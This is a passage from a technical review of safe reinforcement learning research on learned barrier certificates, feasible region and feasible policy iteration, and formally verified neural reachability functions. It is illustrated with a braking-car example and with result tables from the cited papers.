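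*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021), from Princeton and Stanford, presents CRABS, an algorithm that searches a learned model for states where the barrier fails and trains on those counterexamples. Starting from a policy already known to be safe, CRABS had no violations, even during training, on tasks with only two to four state variables. Luo and Ma say it has no end-to-end formal guarantees, because neither the search nor the model's error estimates are reliable in the worst case.

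The 2023 method has less protection during training. The barrier network is untrained at the start, so a policy that satisfies its condition can still crash. The network learns which states are dangerous from the policy's own transitions, and some of those may have to end in violations before B can give useful warnings. Violations do little harm in a simulator, but on a real car the policy would need another safeguard until the barrier was good enough.

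There is little independent evidence of how well the 2023 method performs. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper but doesn't test its algorithm. Its comparison includes an algorithm labelled "CBF", which generally gave up reward to keep costs low. But that algorithm applies a generic barrier condition directly to the cost function, with no learned barrier network, so its results aren't evidence for or against the 2023 method.

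## 2023 to 2026: how large the safe region is and whether a learned barrier can be verified

A valid barrier function can be nearly useless if its safe region is too small. For the braking car, the set of states in which the car is parked is forward invariant and contains no collisions, but a controller that had to stay in it could never drive. The barrier with k = 0.5 is also too restrictive, though less so, because it requires far more clear road than the car needs. Yujie Yang, who led the 2023 barrier paper, and others in Li's group went on to study how large the safe region can be, and then how to prove that a learned region is safe.

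### Labels from the time to the first violation

Training a neural barrier usually takes examples of states labeled safe or unsafe. In *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that inaccurate labels keep barriers from covering the maximum feasible region. The labels tend to come from expert demonstrations or from the constraint function h. An expert visits only some of the safe states, and h ≤ 0 also holds for a car that can no longer stop in time to avoid a collision.

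Their algorithm, feasible region iteration, first learns a different function and takes the labels from that. For a given policy, the constraint decay function is

F(x) = γ^N

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A violating state has N = 0 and F = 1. If the policy never violates the constraint, N is infinite and F = 0.

Suppose the toy car coasts towards the obstacle from 5.6 m at 10 m/s. The first violation comes at step 6, so with γ = 0.9 the function starts at 0.53 and rises through 0.59, 0.66 and so on to 1. The algorithm can learn these values from recorded transitions, without a vehicle model, because F(x) = γF(x′) at every state that does not itself violate the constraint. Each exact pass over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the calculation converges from any starting guess.

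This F describes only the coasting policy. With full braking the same car stops in 5.5 m, so the state belongs to the maximum feasible region. To find such states, the algorithm alternates between identifying the current policy's region and changing the policy to expand it. The function it aims for satisfies

F\*(x) = γ min F\*(x′)

at non-violating states, with the minimum taken over the available actions. At 5.6 m and 10 m/s, F\* = 0, and the barrier network gets the label "safe".

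Yang and colleagues report "near-zero constraint violations" and performance comparable to or better than the baselines. The convergence argument applies to exact values, and a network has trouble distinguishing safe states from states that lead to a distant collision. F is exactly 0 at a safe state, but with γ = 0.99 it is only 0.05 when a collision is 300 steps away.

### Separate updates inside and outside the region

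In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) criticize the Lagrange method, which penalizes violations using an adjustable weight, as slow and unstable. It is slow because, in theory, each new weight requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. It is unstable because it guarantees a good policy only at the end of training, and both the return and the violations can oscillate before then. They classify the group's own 2023 neural barrier method as a Lagrange method, along with the learned safety index and feasible region iteration.

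CPO imposes the full constraint from the start, when a randomly initialized policy is unlikely to meet it, so early training can consist mostly of recovery updates. The group's 2021 algorithm has the same problem.

Feasible policy iteration repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the return of the current policy.
2. Compute a feasibility function, such as γ^N, to find the region where the policy is safe.
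3. Update the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the best return among those that keep the system inside. Outside it, ignore the return and choose the action that lowers the feasibility function most.

A policy that always brakes the toy car at 5 m/s² needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a car 10 m away at that speed lies outside its region. One step of full braking takes that car to 9 m and 9 m/s, and from there the old policy stops in 8.55 m, so the update adds the 10 m state to the region. A car at 20 m is well inside the region, so the update can let it brake less and collect more reward.

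Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that the return inside it never falls. After k rounds,

max |F_k − F\*| ≤ γ^k max |F_0 − F\*|

where F_k belongs to the policy after round k. For γ^N this has a concrete meaning. At any state that some policy could keep safe, F\* = 0, so F_k is at most γ^k and the current policy avoids violations for at least k steps. If the problem has M states, a run of M steps without a violation must end in a loop and stay safe forever. M rounds are therefore always enough to find the maximum feasible region, though M can be enormous.

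The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, a deterministic next state and exact calculations. Continuous states, such as a car's position and speed, require neural networks, and the neural network version of the algorithm accepts a state and action as safe when the learned γ^N is below 0.1. With the paper's γ of 0.99, this threshold ignores any violation 230 or more steps ahead. Yang and colleagues argue that the cut-off is valid when avoiding violations for long enough means avoiding them forever. That condition is plausible for braking but less so for slow drift or a battery running down.

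### Zero violations on small tasks

They tested the network version on four control tasks, starting episodes from a grid of states where safety was possible and training each method three times. They compared it with CPO; soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), both with Lagrange multipliers; and SAC with a hand-written barrier. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

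| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC, Lagrange | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.89 |
| CPO | 4.17 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, Lagrange | 2.78 | 8.70 | 2.90 | 100 |
| SAC, hand-written barrier | 4.17 | 0 | 8.70 | 31.11 |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any task, and its policies were not overly conservative. On a scale where 0 matches a near-optimal planning controller and −1 matches a random policy, its returns ranged from −0.25 for lane keeping to −0.01 for car following. CPO earned a slightly higher return on the pendulum, also with no violations.

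The percentages suggest that the grids were small, since 4.17% is one starting point in 24 and 8.70% is two in 23. Zero violations from about two dozen starting points is a good result, but a grid that small could easily miss a failure between points. The comparison also leaves out the 2023 neural barrier, so it does not test the group's criticism of its own earlier method.

In four Safety Gym navigation tasks, which have many more state variables, feasible policy iteration had near-zero violations in the training curves, again over three runs. CPO was highly unsafe on three of the tasks, and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier was unsafe on two. The hand-written barrier was fairly safe but earned less reward.

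### What a valid barrier leaves out

The group's 2026 tutorial covers these methods with one theory. Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy can meet the training constraint from there. The state is endlessly feasible if this remains true at every later step, whichever constraint-satisfying policy the controller picks. Under the 2021 GCBF condition, the car's state at 10 m and 26 m/s was initially feasible, but the car still crashed.

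With a valid barrier this cannot happen, because the initially feasible states and the endlessly feasible states are the same set, B ≤ 0. But the tutorial proves only that this set lies inside the maximum feasible region. How much of that region the set leaves out depends on the choice of B, and Yang and colleagues say it remains difficult to design a barrier that covers nearly all of it in systems with many variables or no equations.

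Functions that summarize the whole future can, in theory, recover the maximum feasible region. The constraint decay function is one. Another is the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function, which records the worst constraint value along the way:

F(x) = max h(x_t) over all future steps t

For a car that always brakes fully, this function is the car's stopping distance minus its distance from the obstacle. When a neural network represents such a function, approximation errors can break forward invariance, as they can for a neural barrier.

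The braking experiments show how the constraint affects the size of the safe region. When a planning controller had to avoid the obstacle for only the next two steps, it crashed from some states where it could have stopped. With ten steps, its safe region almost matched the maximum. With a barrier constraint, the region grew as k fell from 0.5 to 0.05.

In a second task, a vehicle moving at 1 m/s had to get past a round obstacle. The hand-written barrier certified a clearly smaller region than a learned reachability function, and some vehicles that started outside the barrier's region still avoided the obstacle.

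### Half a metre short

For the braking car, the tutorial equates the set B ≤ 0 at k = 0.05 with the maximum feasible region. In the tutorial's discrete-time model, this set is slightly too large. It includes a car travelling at 10 m/s with 5 m left, which needs 5.5 m to stop. The shortfall is proportional to speed and reaches 1.5 m at 30 m/s.

Whether this causes a crash depends on how the controller uses the function. If the car starts at 10 m and 10 m/s, the barrier condition slows it almost to a stop before it gets near the faulty edge. The tutorial's reachability constraint uses the same formula but requires only that the next value be at most zero. Under that constraint, a controller that minimizes braking would let the car coast to 5 m, where no action satisfies the constraint. It would then brake fully, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 3 m/s.

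The tutorial's safety index avoids the problem. With n = 0.5, k = 0.23 and σ = 0.12, it requires a distance of 5.86 m at 10 m/s. Yang and colleagues made σ slightly positive to allow for numerical errors in the optimizer, and this margin happens to cover the error from the time steps too.

### Searching for a counterexample

A reader can find this error by hand because the barrier is a short formula in two variables. For a neural network, a computer has to search for such errors. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this with Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025.

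They fix a policy and train a network V whose values at or below zero mark the safe region. A solver then looks for two kinds of counterexample:

- a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0, which the network calls safe although it violates the constraint;
- a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(x′) > 0, from which the policy leaves the region.

If the solver proves that neither kind exists, the region is safe and forward invariant under that policy. The proof covers every state in a continuous range, including those between the training samples. With small changes, the same search can check a barrier condition.

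The search is possible because each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear inequalities are easy to check. However, n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. The value network has 64 neurons in its hidden layers, and the invariance check uses it twice, for x and for x′. If a network of the same size predicts the next state, the check involves at least 192 neurons. The solver can rule out most combinations many at a time, but verifying a small network with four state variables could still take more than two hours.

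Yang and colleagues speed this up by training the networks to have fewer linear pieces. They also start with a search that takes less compute, testing 1,000 states at a time and moving along the edge of the region, where counterexamples tend to be. Training on each counterexample removes the error but also tends to shrink the region, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, they train V to be lower at allowed states just outside the region if the policy enters it from them in one step.

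The method produced a verified network on all nine of their test tasks:

| Task | State variables | Share of safe states kept | Training on counterexamples | Final proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 94% | 29 s | 0.5 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 31 s | 3.9 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 91% | 175 s | 11.6 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 185 s | 1.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 91% | 55 s | 2.9 s |
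| Cart and pole | 4 | 40% | 83 s | 171.5 s |
| Point mass | 4 | 59% | 322 s | 48.2 s |
| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 334 s | 311.9 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 854 s | 5.5 s |

The third column compares the verified region with the states from which the fixed policy stayed safe in 100-step simulations. For the robot arm and the cart and pole, the verified region leaves out about 60% of those states. The comparison excludes states that only a better policy could keep safe.

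The robot dog task is an example of why verification is useful. Other researchers had trained an unverified network for this task and used it as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network classed as safe but from which the robot violated the constraint. Their own verified network classed the same state as unsafe.

The proofs still depend on how accurately the equations describe the system. The solver needs piecewise linear functions, so the researchers used neural networks to approximate nonlinear motion and constraints. Only the double integrator and lane-keeping tasks used exact formulas for both. In the other seven tasks, the proof applies to a model that approximates the motion, the constraints, or both. The researchers leave exact verification of nonlinear systems to future work, and they warn that the training loop may fail to produce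 a useful verified region even where one exists.

Six state variables is fairly many for this kind of proof, though far fewer than the 41 variables in the group's 2021 intersection task. According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier methods handled fewer than four, or up to eight in systems with a special structure. Two outside groups had verified related functions for six-variable humanoid and quadrotor models, but training took hours and the regions were small.

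A weaker guarantee may be easier to obtain for larger or noisier systems. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both a barrier and a model of a machine with random disturbances. They bound the probability that the machine leaves the safe set within K steps if the barrier condition holds on average at each step. The bound multiplies the initial safety margin by κ^K, where κ corresponds to 1 − α. With κ = 0.9, only 0.5% of the margin is left after 50 steps, so the bound is weak over long periods unless the disturbances are tiny. When the barrier is a trained network, the safe set in the bound is the one the network has learned, which may include unsafe states.
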